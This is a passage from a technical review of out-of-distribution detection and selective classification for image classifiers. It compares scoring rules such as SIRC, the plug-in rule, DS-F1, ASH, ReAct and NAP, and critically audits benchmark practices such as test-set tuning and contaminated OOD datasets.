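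The open-set classification rate curve, used in open-set recognition, doesn't require weighting the types of error or assuming what share of inputs is OOD. As the threshold falls, it plots the share of ID inputs that the system both accepts and labels correctly against the share of OOD inputs it accepts. The curve reaches its maximum, the classifier's accuracy on ID inputs, when the system accepts everything.

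The area under this curve is the probability that a random ID input has the right label and also scores higher than a random OOD input. In the small example used earlier for AUROC, the ID inputs scored 9, 7, 6 and 3 and the OOD inputs 5, 2 and 1, which gave an AUROC of 11/12. If the classifier mislabels the ID input that scored 6, its three winning pairs no longer count, and the area is 8/12. In general,

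area = a × AUROC_correct

which is the first term in the earlier split of AUROC between correctly labelled and mislabelled ID inputs.

The product is convenient, but it fixes the relative weight of accuracy and AUROC in advance. Near the figures for energy and ASH-S, it acts like a weighted sum in which one point of accuracy changes the area about as much as 1.1 to 1.3 points of AUROC. That weighting may be wrong for an operator who cares far more about labels. The curve also gives no credit for either a wrong label or a rejection, though a doctor reading a diagnostic system's output would probably not consider them equally bad.

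### Rejecting the classifier's own mistakes

In *Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, Averly and Chao argue that a detector should accept an input if the deployed classifier labels it correctly and reject it otherwise, whether the error comes from a new class, a change in appearance or a hard but familiar image. This *model-specific* criterion extends SCOD to covariate shift. Under it, a detector should reject a snowy car only if the classifier would mislabel it.

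The criterion also changes where the threshold goes. The usual one accepts 95% of all ID inputs, including those that the classifier gets wrong. Averly and Chao accept 95% of the correctly labelled ones instead. Leaving out the low-scoring mislabelled inputs allows a higher threshold, which rejects more OOD inputs. On a standard ImageNet ResNet-50, averaged over eight sets of new classes, the change has this effect on the share of OOD inputs accepted:

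| Score | Accepting 95% of all ID inputs | Accepting 95% of correct ID inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 66.1% | 48.6% |
| Energy | 61.4% | 48.6% |

Energy's lead of nearly five points disappears. At the new threshold, energy also accepts 75% of the images that the classifier mislabels, while the softmax score accepts 62%, a difference of about 1,600 wrong labels over the 50,000 validation images. Energy is therefore the worse choice for the system as a whole, even though it is the better detector by the usual test.

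Xia and Bouganis found the same thing on a ResNet-50 trained on 200 ImageNet classes, with iNaturalist photographs as OOD inputs. Energy was no better than softmax at separating OOD inputs from correctly classified ID inputs. It did better in the standard test because it gave misclassified ID inputs higher scores, closer to those of correctly classified ones. The standard test counts misclassified ID inputs as familiar, so it rewards those higher scores, even though they make the model's errors harder to avoid.

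The choice of score can make a large difference on images in unfamiliar styles. The same ResNet-50 correctly labels only 36% of ImageNet-R, a collection of images such as paintings, cartoons and sculptures. With the energy score, the system accepts only 4% of the mislabelled images, but it also accepts fewer than half of the correctly labelled ones. With the softmax score, it accepts 34% of the mislabelled images and 86% of the correctly labelled ones. Which score is better again depends on how serious each kind of error is. Averly and Chao compare them using the F1 score, which balances precision and recall, and softmax gets 69.8% to energy's 60.4%.

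They tested five scores on several networks. Softmax was best at catching mislabelled ID inputs on every network, but no score was best for new classes on all of them. They left out ReAct because it can change the classifier's accuracy, and with it the set of inputs that a detector should accept. The same problem affects any single-path edit under this criterion. If an edit makes the classifier mislabel the hardest images, the detector has only easier ones left to accept, and its error rates may improve even though the system has got worse. Accuracy therefore has to be reported alongside model-specific results. Two-path use avoids the problem because it keeps the labels, and therefore the set of inputs to accept, fixed.

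### The best possible rule for rejecting

Given the costs, there is an optimal way to decide which inputs to reject. Narasimhan and colleagues write the cost of a system as

(1 − c_in − c_out) × P(an ID input is accepted and mislabelled) + c_in × P(an ID input is rejected) + c_out × P(an OOD input is accepted)

Each probability is conditional on the input's type, so the weights combine the costs with how common each type is. The weight c_in applies to every rejected ID input, whether or not the classifier's prediction was correct.

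Now consider one input x. Let e be the chance that its most probable label is wrong, and let r be P_out(x)/P_in(x), which says how much more common such an input is among OOD inputs than among ID ones. Dividing all costs by P_in(x), rejecting x costs c_in and accepting it costs (1 − c_in − c_out) e + c_out r. The best rule compares the two and rejects x if

(1 − c_in − c_out) e + c_out r > c_in

With c_in = 0.1 and c_out = 0.5, for example, the weight on wrong labels is 0.4, and the rule treats four inputs as follows:

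| Input | e | r | Cost of accepting | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear and familiar | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.045 | accept |
| Familiar but ambiguous | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.130 | reject |
| Confident but unfamiliar | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.254 | reject |
| A little doubtful on both counts | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.120 | reject |

If c_out is zero, the rule reduces to a threshold on the classifier's confidence, as in classic selective classification. If c_in and c_out add up to one, wrong labels carry no penalty and the rule depends only on r, which is pure OOD detection. Neither special case is enough for the full problem, because a confidence threshold accepts unfamiliar inputs that get high confidence, and a threshold on r accepts ambiguous ones.

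In practice nobody knows e or r exactly, so Narasimhan and colleagues' *plug-in* method estimates them. It uses the maximum softmax probability for confidence and an existing OOD score for the ratio P_in(x)/P_out(x), the inverse of r. The operator limits the share of inputs the system may reject, and one parameter is tuned to meet that limit.

### SIRC

Xia and Bouganis had earlier combined two scores in a different way. Softmax Information Retaining Combination (SIRC) starts with a softmax-based score S_1, which is good at spotting wrong labels, and adjusts it with a second score S_2 that tends to be lower for OOD inputs:

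C = −(S_1^max − S_1) × (1 + exp(−b [S_2 − a]))

S_1^max is the highest possible value of S_1, which is 1 when S_1 is the maximum softmax probability. The second score, S_2, can be the sum of the absolute feature values or a *residual* score, which falls as more of an input's features lie outside the main directions of the training features. SIRC needs only ID data to set its parameters, a and b. It sets a to three standard deviations below the average of S_2, and b to one over the standard deviation.

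For an image with an average S_2, the factor in the second pair of brackets is 1.05, so SIRC ranks ordinary images almost exactly as softmax does. For an image whose S_2 is five standard deviations below the average, the factor is 8.4. If that image has a softmax probability of 0.90, it gets the same SIRC score as an ordinary image with a probability of 0.20, and the system will very likely reject it.

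But an image with a softmax probability of 0.99 and the same very low S_2 gets the same rank as an ordinary image with a probability of 0.92. Because SIRC multiplies the two signals, a highly confident prediction can outweigh strong evidence that an image is unfamiliar. The optimal rule adds them, so enough evidence of novelty leads to rejection however confident the classifier is. Narasimhan and colleagues note that SIRC can't match the optimal rule in general because of its form.

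### Being optimal in theory

In their experiments, Narasimhan and colleagues gave accepted OOD inputs three times the weight of wrong labels and made half of the test inputs OOD. The table shows the area under the risk-coverage curve for two networks, each with two of the OOD sets. Because of the weights, these values aren't plain error rates:

| Method | CIFAR-100, house numbers | CIFAR-100, Places | ImageNet, LSUN | ImageNet, ImageNet-O |
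|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.307 | 0.338 | 0.234 | 0.325 |
| Energy | 0.282 | 0.328 | 0.246 | 0.330 |
| SIRC, residual | 0.258 | 0.333 | 0.198 | 0.327 |
| Plug-in, residual | 0.205 | 0.324 | 0.170 | 0.378 |
| Plug-in, feature norm | 0.223 | 0.318 | 0.257 | 0.333 |

The plug-in rule with the residual score performed best on five of the eight ImageNet test sets, often by a clear margin. It was much worse than plain softmax on ImageNet-O, whose images were selected to fool classifiers. The plug-in rule with the feature norm was worse than softmax on all eight test sets.

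The rule is optimal only if its inputs are accurate. The second score has to estimate a ratio of probabilities, which the feature norm (the size of a feature vector) was not designed to do. A poor estimate enters the sum directly, whereas SIRC limits its effect by staying close to softmax for most images. In the same ImageNet tests, SIRC with the feature norm was never more than 0.007 worse than softmax. An operator without OOD data to check the estimates may reasonably prefer SIRC, even though it is not optimal in theory.

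Another version, like WOODS, uses unlabelled wild data. It learns the ratio through an extra output trained to distinguish ID from wild inputs. When the OOD part of the wild data came from the same source as the test set, this version did best on five of six CIFAR-100 tests, even when only 10% of the wild data was OOD. When the sources differed, the versions trained only on ID data often did better.

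### Two thresholds

*From Misclassifications to Outliers* (Li, Sha and colleagues, 2026) uses two scores, each with its own threshold. One measures how familiar the input is, and the other measures how likely its predicted label is to be right. The system accepts an input only if it passes both thresholds.

The DS-F1 measure (for "double scoring") starts from the number of ID inputs that the system both accepts and labels correctly. Precision is this number divided by the number of accepted inputs, and recall is it divided by the number of ID inputs. F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and DS-F1 is the highest F1 that any pair of thresholds reaches.

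Four inputs are enough to show how a second threshold can help:

| Input | Familiarity score | Confidence score |
|---|---|---|
| ID, correct label | 3 | 0.90 |
| ID, correct label | 2 | 0.80 |
| ID, wrong label | 3 | 0.40 |
| OOD | 1 | 0.95 |

The best threshold on familiarity alone accepts the three ID inputs, including one the classifier mislabels, while the best threshold on confidence alone accepts the two correctly labelled inputs and the OOD one. Precision and recall are 2/3 in both cases, so F1 is 0.67. Requiring at least 2 for familiarity and 0.8 for confidence accepts only the two correctly labelled inputs, which raises F1 to 0.80. This is the maximum, because the mislabelled input counts against recall even when the system rightly rejects it. For a classifier with accuracy a, the maximum F1 is 2a/(1 + a).

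The companion measure, DS-AURC, is the area under a risk-coverage curve. Li and colleagues define coverage as the share of ID inputs accepted. Many pairs of thresholds can give the same coverage, so DS-AURC uses the pair with the lowest selective risk at each coverage level.

Two separate thresholds aren't optimal either. If each were set where that type of doubt alone would justify rejection, they would accept the fourth input in the table for the optimal rule, which is a little doubtful on both counts. The optimal rule adds the two doubts and rejects it. The advantage of two thresholds is that each score only has to rank inputs well, without estimating a probability or a ratio.

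### What the second score adds

Li and colleagues tested a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, with softmax as the confidence score and many other detectors as the familiarity score. The table gives the best F1 for each detector alone and the DS-F1 when paired with softmax, all in percent:

| Familiarity score | Near-OOD, alone | Near-OOD, with softmax | Far-OOD, alone | Far-OOD, with softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
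| Softmax | 67.42 | 67.42 | 57.03 | 57.03 |
| Energy | 66.62 | 67.42 | 57.41 | 57.76 |
| ReAct | 66.32 | 67.43 | 58.03 | 58.44 |
| KNN | 67.10 | 67.67 | 57.47 | 58.26 |
| ViM | 59.91 | 67.46 | 55.07 | 58.94 |
| GRAM | 53.23 | 67.42 | 46.09 | 59.16 |

For near-OOD inputs, the best pair of scores improves on softmax alone by only a quarter of a point. For far-OOD inputs, the best pair gains 2.1 points, and the average risk (DS-AURC) falls from 0.368 to 0.313.

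GRAM is the worst detector in the table when used alone but the best one to combine with softmax on far-OOD inputs, so ranking the detectors individually would not reveal this pairing. This fits Krumpl and colleagues' study, where GRAM separated OOD inputs from ID ones well but could hardly tell correct labels from wrong ones. Softmax adds the ability to tell correct labels from wrong ones.

The combined scores from earlier work did less well here than in the papers that introduced them. Used alone, SIRC lowered AURC on CIFAR-100 from 0.203 to between 0.198 and 0.199 for near-OOD inputs, and the plug-in rule with the feature norm matched softmax almost exactly. On an ImageNet vision transformer, both were slightly worse than softmax. Xia and Bouganis claimed that SIRC consistently matches or beats softmax on convolutional networks. The transformer result doesn't contradict that claim, but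 it limits how far the claim extends.

One set of results conflicts with the definition of DS-F1. An input has to pass both thresholds, so swapping the roles of the two scores shouldn't change the result. But the near-OOD DS-F1 is 67.46% with ViM for familiarity and softmax for confidence, and 47.25% with the roles swapped. The second figure is also below the 67.42% of softmax alone, which should be impossible because a low enough ViM threshold would have no effect. Li and colleagues conclude that ViM is a poor confidence score, which may well be true, but the drop more likely occurred because their search missed part of ViM's range of thresholds.

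### Does a joint measure settle disagreements?

Li and colleagues introduce their measures by comparing two CIFAR-100 networks, one with standard training and one trained with CutMix, that rank differently depending on which of the usual measures is used. With handwritten digits as the OOD inputs, the CutMix network was better at OOD detection, while the standard network was better at ranking its correct predictions above its wrong ones. Their accuracies were close, at 77.32% for the standard network and 77.81% for the CutMix network. The standard network scored better on both DS-F1 and DS-AURC.

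That conclusion depends on which familiarity score is used. The comparison used KLM, which compares an image's softmax output with typical outputs for each class. With KNN and the broader collection of far-OOD sets, CutMix has a higher DS-F1 than the standard network (59.83% against 58.26%) and a lower average risk. The standard network still does better on near-OOD inputs. The difference in how well the networks rank their own labels is also uncertain, because CutMix's AURC varied across the three training runs by about as much as it differed from the standard network's.

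Unlike AUROC, both F1 and selective risk also depend on the share of OOD inputs in the test set. With softmax on CIFAR-100, F1 differs by ten points between near-OOD and far-OOD inputs, but the far-OOD inputs aren't necessarily much harder, since AUROC is nearly the same for both (80.82% and 79.31%). A joint measure describes only the mixture it was computed on, so an operator who expects OOD inputs to be rare should recompute it with a realistic share.

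### Thresholds chosen before the test

Adding a second threshold can never lower the best F1 on the test set, because the search can always set that threshold so low that it has no effect. Li and colleagues present this as a guarantee, but it holds for any second score, even a random one. A fair comparison has to choose the thresholds on other data.

They ran one such check, with softmax for confidence and ReAct for familiarity. They chose the thresholds using CIFAR-100 validation images and CIFAR-10 as the OOD set, then tested on CIFAR-100 test images and handwritten digits:

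| Rule | F1 on validation data | F1 on test, validation thresholds | F1 on test, thresholds tuned on test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax only | 31.5% | 24.4% | 27.2% |
| ReAct only | 31.7% | 24.9% | 30.3% |
| Both | 33.2% | 26.0% | 31.9% |

The pair still wins with thresholds chosen in advance, by 1.1 points over ReAct alone. That is some evidence that the benefit is real, though it comes from one pair of scores and one OOD test set. (The F1 values are low partly because this test set must contain far more OOD than ID images. Otherwise, simply accepting everything would already give a higher F1.)

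The loss from using the wrong thresholds is much larger. With thresholds from validation, the pair drops from 31.9% to 26.0%, which is below what ReAct alone would reach with the right threshold. The best softmax threshold for the pair was 0.927 on the validation data and 0.371 on the test data. The DS-F1 figures in the main results all use thresholds tuned on the test set, so they describe what a system could reach if its operator already knew which OOD inputs would arrive. A validation set that resembles the expected traffic is likely to help more than a second score.

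### SURE+ and the part played by accuracy

Li and colleagues also propose a training recipe, SURE+, meant to improve classification, the ranking of correct and wrong labels, and OOD detection together. It extends an earlier recipe called SURE. The network trains on ordinary images, on blends of two images, and on images mixed with textures as in PixMix. The optimizer looks for weights where small changes barely affect the loss, and the final network uses a running average of the weights. The results for CIFAR-100 use softmax for both scores, so the second threshold plays no part in them:

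| Training | ID accuracy | Near-OOD AUROC | Far-OOD AUROC | Near-OOD F1 | Far-OOD F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 77.32% | 80.82% | 79.31% | 67.42% | 57.03% |
| SURE | 80.55% | 79.23% | 74.24% | 68.07% | 53.09% |
| SURE+ | 81.66% | 82.06% | 82.95% | 70.67% | 61.35% |

SURE raises accuracy by three points but makes OOD detection worse. SURE+ is better than standard training in every column and dominates both other networks on accuracy and detection. Pairing softmax with GRAM raises SURE+'s far-OOD F1 further, to 64.76%.

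Much of the gain in F1 probably comes from accuracy. F1 is twice the number of accepted correct labels divided by the sum of accepted inputs and ID inputs. If SURE+ accepted as many inputs as the standard network and its accepted correct labels rose in proportion to accuracy, F1 would be about 71.2% for near-OOD inputs and 60.2% for far-OOD ones, compared with actual figures of 70.67% and 61.35%. The estimate is rough because accepted inputs already have above-average accuracy. But it means that a higher DS-F1 alone doesn't show better detection, and AUROC is still needed to distinguish gains in detection from gains in accuracy. SURE+ did improve AUROC, by 1.2 points on near-OOD inputs and 3.6 on far-OOD ones.

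On ImageNet, Li and colleagues fine-tuned a large pre-trained vision transformer. SURE+ reached 88.49% accuracy, compared with 86.89% for standard fine-tuning, and raised F1 with softmax by about 1.7 points for both near-OOD and far-OOD inputs. But PixMix, paired with a score based on distances in feature space, had the lowest DS-AURC for near-OOD inputs, at 0.140, while the best for SURE+ was 0.145. PixMix had an accuracy of 87.32%, so an operator who expects mostly near-OOD inputs still has to choose between its lower DS-AURC and the higher accuracy of SURE+.

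## Testing a claim that the frontier has improved

A method improves the frontier only if it beats older methods under the same conditions. Papers often copy earlier results instead of rerunning the older methods, so small differences in the base model, the image preparation or the test data can look like progress. ASH is a good case to check because Djurisic and colleagues published enough detail for a reader to redo parts of their frontier plot.

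### Two figures for the same loss

The ASH paper reports that ReAct lowers a ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet from 76.13% to 73.75%, a loss of 2.38 points. The ReAct paper reports the same final accuracy but a starting accuracy of 75.08%, so the loss is only 1.33 points. Over 50,000 images, these losses amount to 1,190 and 665 fewer correct predictions, respectively.

Djurisic and colleagues probably measured the starting figure themselves and took the final one from the ReAct paper. They say they copied ReAct's detection results, and a rerun that started a point higher would be unlikely to end at exactly 73.75%.

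It is less clear why the unmodified network had an accuracy of only 75.08%, when Zhang and colleagues measured 76.18% and Krumpl and colleagues 76.19%. The difference may come from how the images were prepared. Krumpl and colleagues resize each image to 256 by 256 pixels and then cut out the central 224 by 224, while Sun and colleagues write only that they resize images to 224 by 224. If they skipped the crop, objects would have been about 12% smaller in the network's input, which could plausibly lower accuracy by a point. But their description may be shorthand for the usual procedure, and a different set of trained weights could also explain the gap.

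Detection results change between setups too. For another experiment, Djurisic and colleagues reran the older scores themselves, and most came out better than the copied figures:

| Score | AUROC, copied | AUROC, rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 81.99% | 82.82% |
| ODIN | 85.41% | 87.57% |
| Energy | 86.17% | 87.05% |
| ReAct | 92.95% | 92.95% |

ReAct's figure and its FPR95 are both the same to the second decimal. The paper describes all of these results as reimplementations, but the ReAct row also looks copied. A real rerun might have raised ReAct's figure by a point or so as well.

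A fair rerun uses the same weights file, image preparation and test images for every method, and measures the unmodified network in the same run. A reader who can't rerun anything should at least measure each method's accuracy loss from the baseline in its own paper.

### A full sweep against a single point

Subtracting ReAct's own losses from 76.13% gives a rough idea of what a consistent plot would look like. It assumes that the losses would be the same in the other setup. As before, p is the percentage of ID feature values below ReAct's ceiling:

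| System | Accuracy in the ASH paper | Accuracy with ReAct's own loss | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 76.13% | 76.13% | 86.17% |
| ReAct, p = 99 | – | 76.17% | 90.45% |
| ReAct, p = 95 | – | 75.81% | 92.39% |
| ReAct, p = 90 | 73.75% | 74.80% | 92.95% |
| ASH-B, 65% pruned | 74.12% | 74.12% | 95.06% |
| ASH-S, 90% pruned | 74.98% | 74.98% | 95.12% |

ASH-S still dominates ReAct at p = 90, but its lead in accuracy shrinks from 1.23 points to 0.18. ASH-B no longer dominates ReAct, which is now 0.68 points more accurate.

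Another weakness of the ASH plot is that it shows ASH at many pruning strengths but ReAct only at p = 90, the setting with the best detection and a fairly large loss of accuracy. At p = 99, ReAct keeps essentially full accuracy and gains more than four points of AUROC over energy, so it would replace energy at the accurate end of the frontier. Light pruning with ASH-S might do even better, but the paper's tables give no AUROC for ASH-S below 70% pruning. The evidence that ASH improves the frontier is therefore much stronger at the detection end than at the accuracy end.

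### Which data each method used for tuning

Sun and colleagues chose ReAct's setting from seven candidates, using images of pure Gaussian noise as stand-ins for OOD inputs. They didn't use the real OOD test sets to make the choice, yet the chosen setting, p = 90, was also the best on those sets.

Djurisic and colleagues list the pruning percentages they used but don't name the data they used to choose them. They describe these versions as the "best performing" ones, so they may have chosen them from test results. For ASH-S on a ResNet-50, this hardly matters, because every setting they tested from 70% to 95% pruning has a higher AUROC than ReAct. It matters much more on other networks:

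| Network | Energy | ASH-B, 65% pruned | ASH-B, 90% pruned | ASH-S, 90% pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 86.17% | 95.06% | 94.24% | 95.12% |
| DenseNet-121 | 87.66% | 87.35% | 93.34% | 93.09% |
| VGG-16 | 88.17% | 92.19% | – | 88.91% |

Using the ResNet-50 setting of ASH-B on the DenseNet would give a slightly lower AUROC than plain energy. ASH needs no statistics from the training data, as its paper emphasizes, but it does need some data to choose the pruning percentage for a new network.

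Tuning on test results can also favour a rival. For a combination of DICE and ReAct on MobileNetV2, a small network, Djurisic and colleagues tried nine pairs of settings and reported the best. Its AUROC was 92.68%, against 92.13% for ASH-B, and the extra attempts may account for some of that lead. If ten settings were equally good and chance independently moved each measured AUROC by about 0.3 points, the best of the ten would look almost half a point better than it is.

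Zhang and colleagues criticize earlier papers, including the one on ODIN, for using test samples to choose settings. In OpenOOD v1.5 they provide separate validation data for tuning. For ImageNet, this consists of 5,000 ID images and 1,763 OOD images, and the OOD validation and test classes don't overlap. This is much fairer, but tuning may still help more on OpenImage-O, one of the far-OOD test sets, than on the others, because the OOD validation images also come from it.

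### OOD test sets full of known objects

All these comparisons assume that the OOD images contain nothing from the classes the classifier was trained on. *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) checked this by inspecting 400 random images from each of the common OOD test sets for ImageNet. Of the sampled Places images, 59.5% showed something from one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Some categories overlap, such as "hayfield" in Places and "hay" in ImageNet. Other test images happen to contain an object from an ImageNet class, such as a zebra in a photograph labelled "striped".

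At the usual threshold, a perfect detector would accept about 95% of the images with known objects, and the test would count every one of them as a mistake. Its measured FPR95 would therefore be 0.95 times the share of such images:

| OOD set | Images with a known object | FPR95 of a perfect detector | Lowest FPR95 in the ASH paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 2.5% | 2.4% | 11.49% (ASH-S) |
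| Textures | 25.6% | 24.3% | 11.93% (ASH-S) |
| Places | 59.5% | 56.5% | 33.45% (ASH-B) |

On Textures and Places, the best published results are better than a perfect detector would achieve, because some images labeled OOD contain known objects. ASH-B rejects 66.55% of the Places images, but only about 40.5% of them are OOD. Even if it caught all of those, it also rejected at least 44% of the images with known objects. Many of these rejections may be understandable, since the object can be small or partly hidden, but a lower FPR95 on Places is no longer clear evidence of a better detector.

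Contamination can even reverse a ranking. Suppose half the images in an OOD test set show known objects. Detector A accepts 10% of the real OOD images and 70% of the known ones, while detector B accepts 20% and 40%. A is better on both counts, but its measured FPR95 is 40% and B's is 30%. Bitterwolf and colleagues found real images on which this happens. In a photograph of a flying fox, a vision transformer recognized the oranges in the background, which counted as an error. A weaker ResNet-50 mistook the animal for a squirrel monkey, but with so little confidence that it rejected the image, which counted as a correct detection.

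Bitterwolf and colleagues removed the images with known objects from their Places sample. FPR95 then improved by 19.6% for the softmax score and by 26.3% for the Mahalanobis score, which measures distance in feature space, so the contaminated set had hidden part of the difference between the two scores.

This affects the comparison of ASH and ReAct, because ReAct beats ASH-S only on Places and SUN, the two sets of scenes. Bitterwolf and colleagues didn't survey SUN, but Sun and colleagues list hayfield, cornfield and ocean among its categories, which Bitterwolf and colleagues name as problems in Places. ReAct's advantage on scenes may therefore come partly from rejecting known objects. Both ASH-S and ASH-B detect better than ReAct on iNaturalist, the one nearly clean set. That supports the ASH paper's ranking, though only for plants, since the set covers nothing else.

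Bitterwolf and colleagues built a replacement called NINCO, with 5,879 images in 64 classes, and checked every image themselves. They tested eleven detectors on many networks and found that many of the detectors did not consistently improve on the plain softmax score. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes another human-checked set, ImageNet-OOD, with 31,807 images in 637 classes.

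The near-OOD group for ImageNet in OpenOOD v1.5 is made up of NINCO and SSB-hard. Bitterwolf and colleagues found in-distribution objects in 41.6% of their SSB-hard sample, so even if the two sets count equally, about a fifth of the near-OOD result depends on images that aren't really OOD. The result for NINCO alone is more trustworthy than the group average.

### Near-OOD results and independent tests

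A detector can lead on average over far-OOD sets but lose that lead on near-OOD inputs. On a CIFAR-10 network, ASH-S accepts an average of 15.05% of the images from six OOD sets of textures, house numbers and scenes, while ReAct accepts 26.45%. With CIFAR-100 as the OOD set, *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Neural Activation Prior* reports 48.74% for ASH and 48.77% for ReAct. ReAct has a slightly higher AUROC there, at 90.55% against 89.93%.

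Independent tests support the ASH paper on ImageNet but not on CIFAR-10. In Zhang and colleagues' OpenOOD v1.5 benchmark, ASH detects better than the other post-hoc methods on ImageNet-1K but worse than the plain softmax score on CIFAR-10. In the ASH paper, Djurisic and colleagues report a CIFAR-10 AUROC of 96.61% for ASH-S, against 92.46% for softmax. The two studies used different CIFAR-10 networks, and ASH's performance seems to depend heavily on the network. Zhang and colleagues conclude that no single method is best on every dataset, and Krumpl and colleagues found that the ranking also changed with the training recipe.

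### The neural activation prior

The neural activation prior (NAP), from 2024, is a score that an operator can combine with an existing detector. A ResNet-50 computes each of its 2,048 features by averaging a grid of 49 activations, one for each region of the image. This averaging, called global pooling, discards the pattern within the grid. NAP uses that pattern, on the assumption that a familiar image produces a strong response in one place and an unfamiliar image produces mostly weak, scattered ones.

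For each grid, NAP divides the largest activation by the mean plus a small constant and squares the result:

(max / (mean + ε))²

The NAP score is the average of this quantity over all the grids. The paper uses ε = 1. With only four activations per grid, the effect looks like this:

| Activations | Mean | Maximum | Squared ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 0, 0, 0 | 2 | 8 | 7.1 |
| 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.4 |

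After pooling, both grids give the same feature, 2, so a detector that uses only the features can't tell them apart.

To combine NAP with the energy score, the paper multiplies the two, with a weight w between 0 and 1:

score = (−E)^w × NAP^(1 − w)

Computing NAP doesn't alter the activations, so combining it with energy leaves every label unchanged. When NAP is combined with ReAct or ASH in single-path use, that detector's edits change the same labels as they would without NAP. At a fixed setting, adding NAP therefore cannot reduce the accuracy loss of such methods, although the paper says it can. NAP can help only indirectly, by improving detection enough for the operator to choose a milder setting.

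The paper's appendix plots accuracy against AUROC on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 without listing the accuracies. The AUROC figures still allow a partial check:

| Combination | Can change labels | CIFAR-10 AUROC | CIFAR-100 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAP with KNN | no | 98.38% | 91.54% |
| NAP with energy | no | 98.15% | 92.84% |
| NAP with ReAct | yes | 98.02% | 93.18% |
| NAP with DICE | yes | 97.47% | 92.23% |

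On CIFAR-10, NAP with KNN has the best detection and keeps all the classifier's labels, so it loses no accuracy. On CIFAR-100, NAP with ReAct detects slightly better than NAP with energy, and a small trade-off may remain. These results are decent evidence that NAP improves several detectors on these networks.

The evidence for NAP is weaker elsewhere. The main ImageNet results are for MobileNetV2. On a ResNet-50, NAP with energy reaches an AUROC of 92.02%, compared with 87.05% for energy alone, 92.95% for ReAct and 95.12% for ASH-S. With a single path, NAP with energy dominates energy alone and belongs on the frontier because it does not reduce accuracy, but with two paths, both ReAct and ASH-S dominate it. NAP's gains are also smaller on near-OOD inputs. Adding NAP to energy raises AUROC by 0.9 points with CIFAR-100 as the OOD set, compared with 3.5 points on the six other sets.

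The paper tuned w on CIFAR and ImageNet images with fifteen kinds of corruption as stand-ins for OOD inputs. This avoids using test outliers, but it favors values of w that make the detector reject corrupted images of known classes. Full-spectrum evaluation counts those rejections as mistakes.

The paper's claimed 48.23% reduction in the false positive rate on CIFAR-10 is relative. In absolute terms, FPR95 falls by 7.26 points, from 15.05% for ASH alone to 7.79% for NAP with KNN, so the comparison changes the underlying detector as well as adding NAP. The table of results for individual OOD sets also seems to have two columns swapped for DICE. It lists an FPR95 of 0.38% on Textures and 45.87% on LSUN-Crop, a set of cropped scenes, while the ASH paper lists 41.90% and 0.26%. A swap wouldn't change the averages, but it would badly mislead an operator interested in textures.

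### Chance differences

The NAP paper omits error bars, explaining that the method is deterministic. The same network and images always produce the same result, but retraining the network or drawing a new sample of test images would change it. In the ASH paper's CIFAR-10 table, DICE's average FPR95 is 20.83%, plus or minus 1.58 points. On house numbers alone, the margin is 5.10 points.

The number of test images also limits how precisely detection can be measured. If a detector accepts 20% of 10,000 OOD images, the standard error is √(0.2 × 0.8 / 10,000), or 0.4 points. On NINCO, with fewer images and an FPR95 near 50%, it is about 0.65 points. As with accuracy, part of this error cancels when two detectors score the same images. A paired bootstrap accounts for this by repeatedly resampling the test images with replacement and recomputing the difference between the two detectors on each sample.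 The range of those differences shows how much the result depends on the choice of images.

A bootstrap doesn't measure variation between training runs. To measure that, a researcher has to train the network several times, which takes a lot of compute on ImageNet. Testing several published networks takes much less compute and also shows whether the method works beyond a single training recipe.

### Claims after ASH

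*Activation Subspaces for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports an AUROC 1.03 points higher than SCALE's. The ASH paper includes two AUROC results for Energy, one copied from earlier work and one rerun, and they differ by 0.88 points. A one-point gain is therefore convincing only if the same researchers ran both methods in the same setup.

Tuning is the main concern when evaluating Ranked Activation Shift (2026), because the method needs no OOD data and SCALE usually does. An operator who has OOD data can decide whether to switch by comparing the method with a well-tuned SCALE, while a comparison with SCALE at a default percentile is more relevant to an operator who has none. Ranked Activation Shift can also change the predicted labels, so a claim about the single-path frontier needs an accuracy figure for every network.

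### What to report

The quickest check on a frontier plot is whether every method on it starts from the same unmodified accuracy. For a full check, a reader needs the following from the paper:

- the source of each base model's weights, the exact image preparation, and the unmodified accuracy from the same run
- results on several base models, including at least one with a modern training recipe
- which results the researchers copied and which they measured
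- whether the label and the detection score come from one path or two, with the accuracy for each use
- the full range of settings for every method, including the older ones
- the data used for tuning, the number of settings tried, and any source shared with the test sets
- accuracy and detection for each test set separately, with the share of known objects in each OOD set where someone has checked it
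- the number of training runs, the spread between them, and intervals for the differences between methods
- the extra computation and memory per image, including any second path
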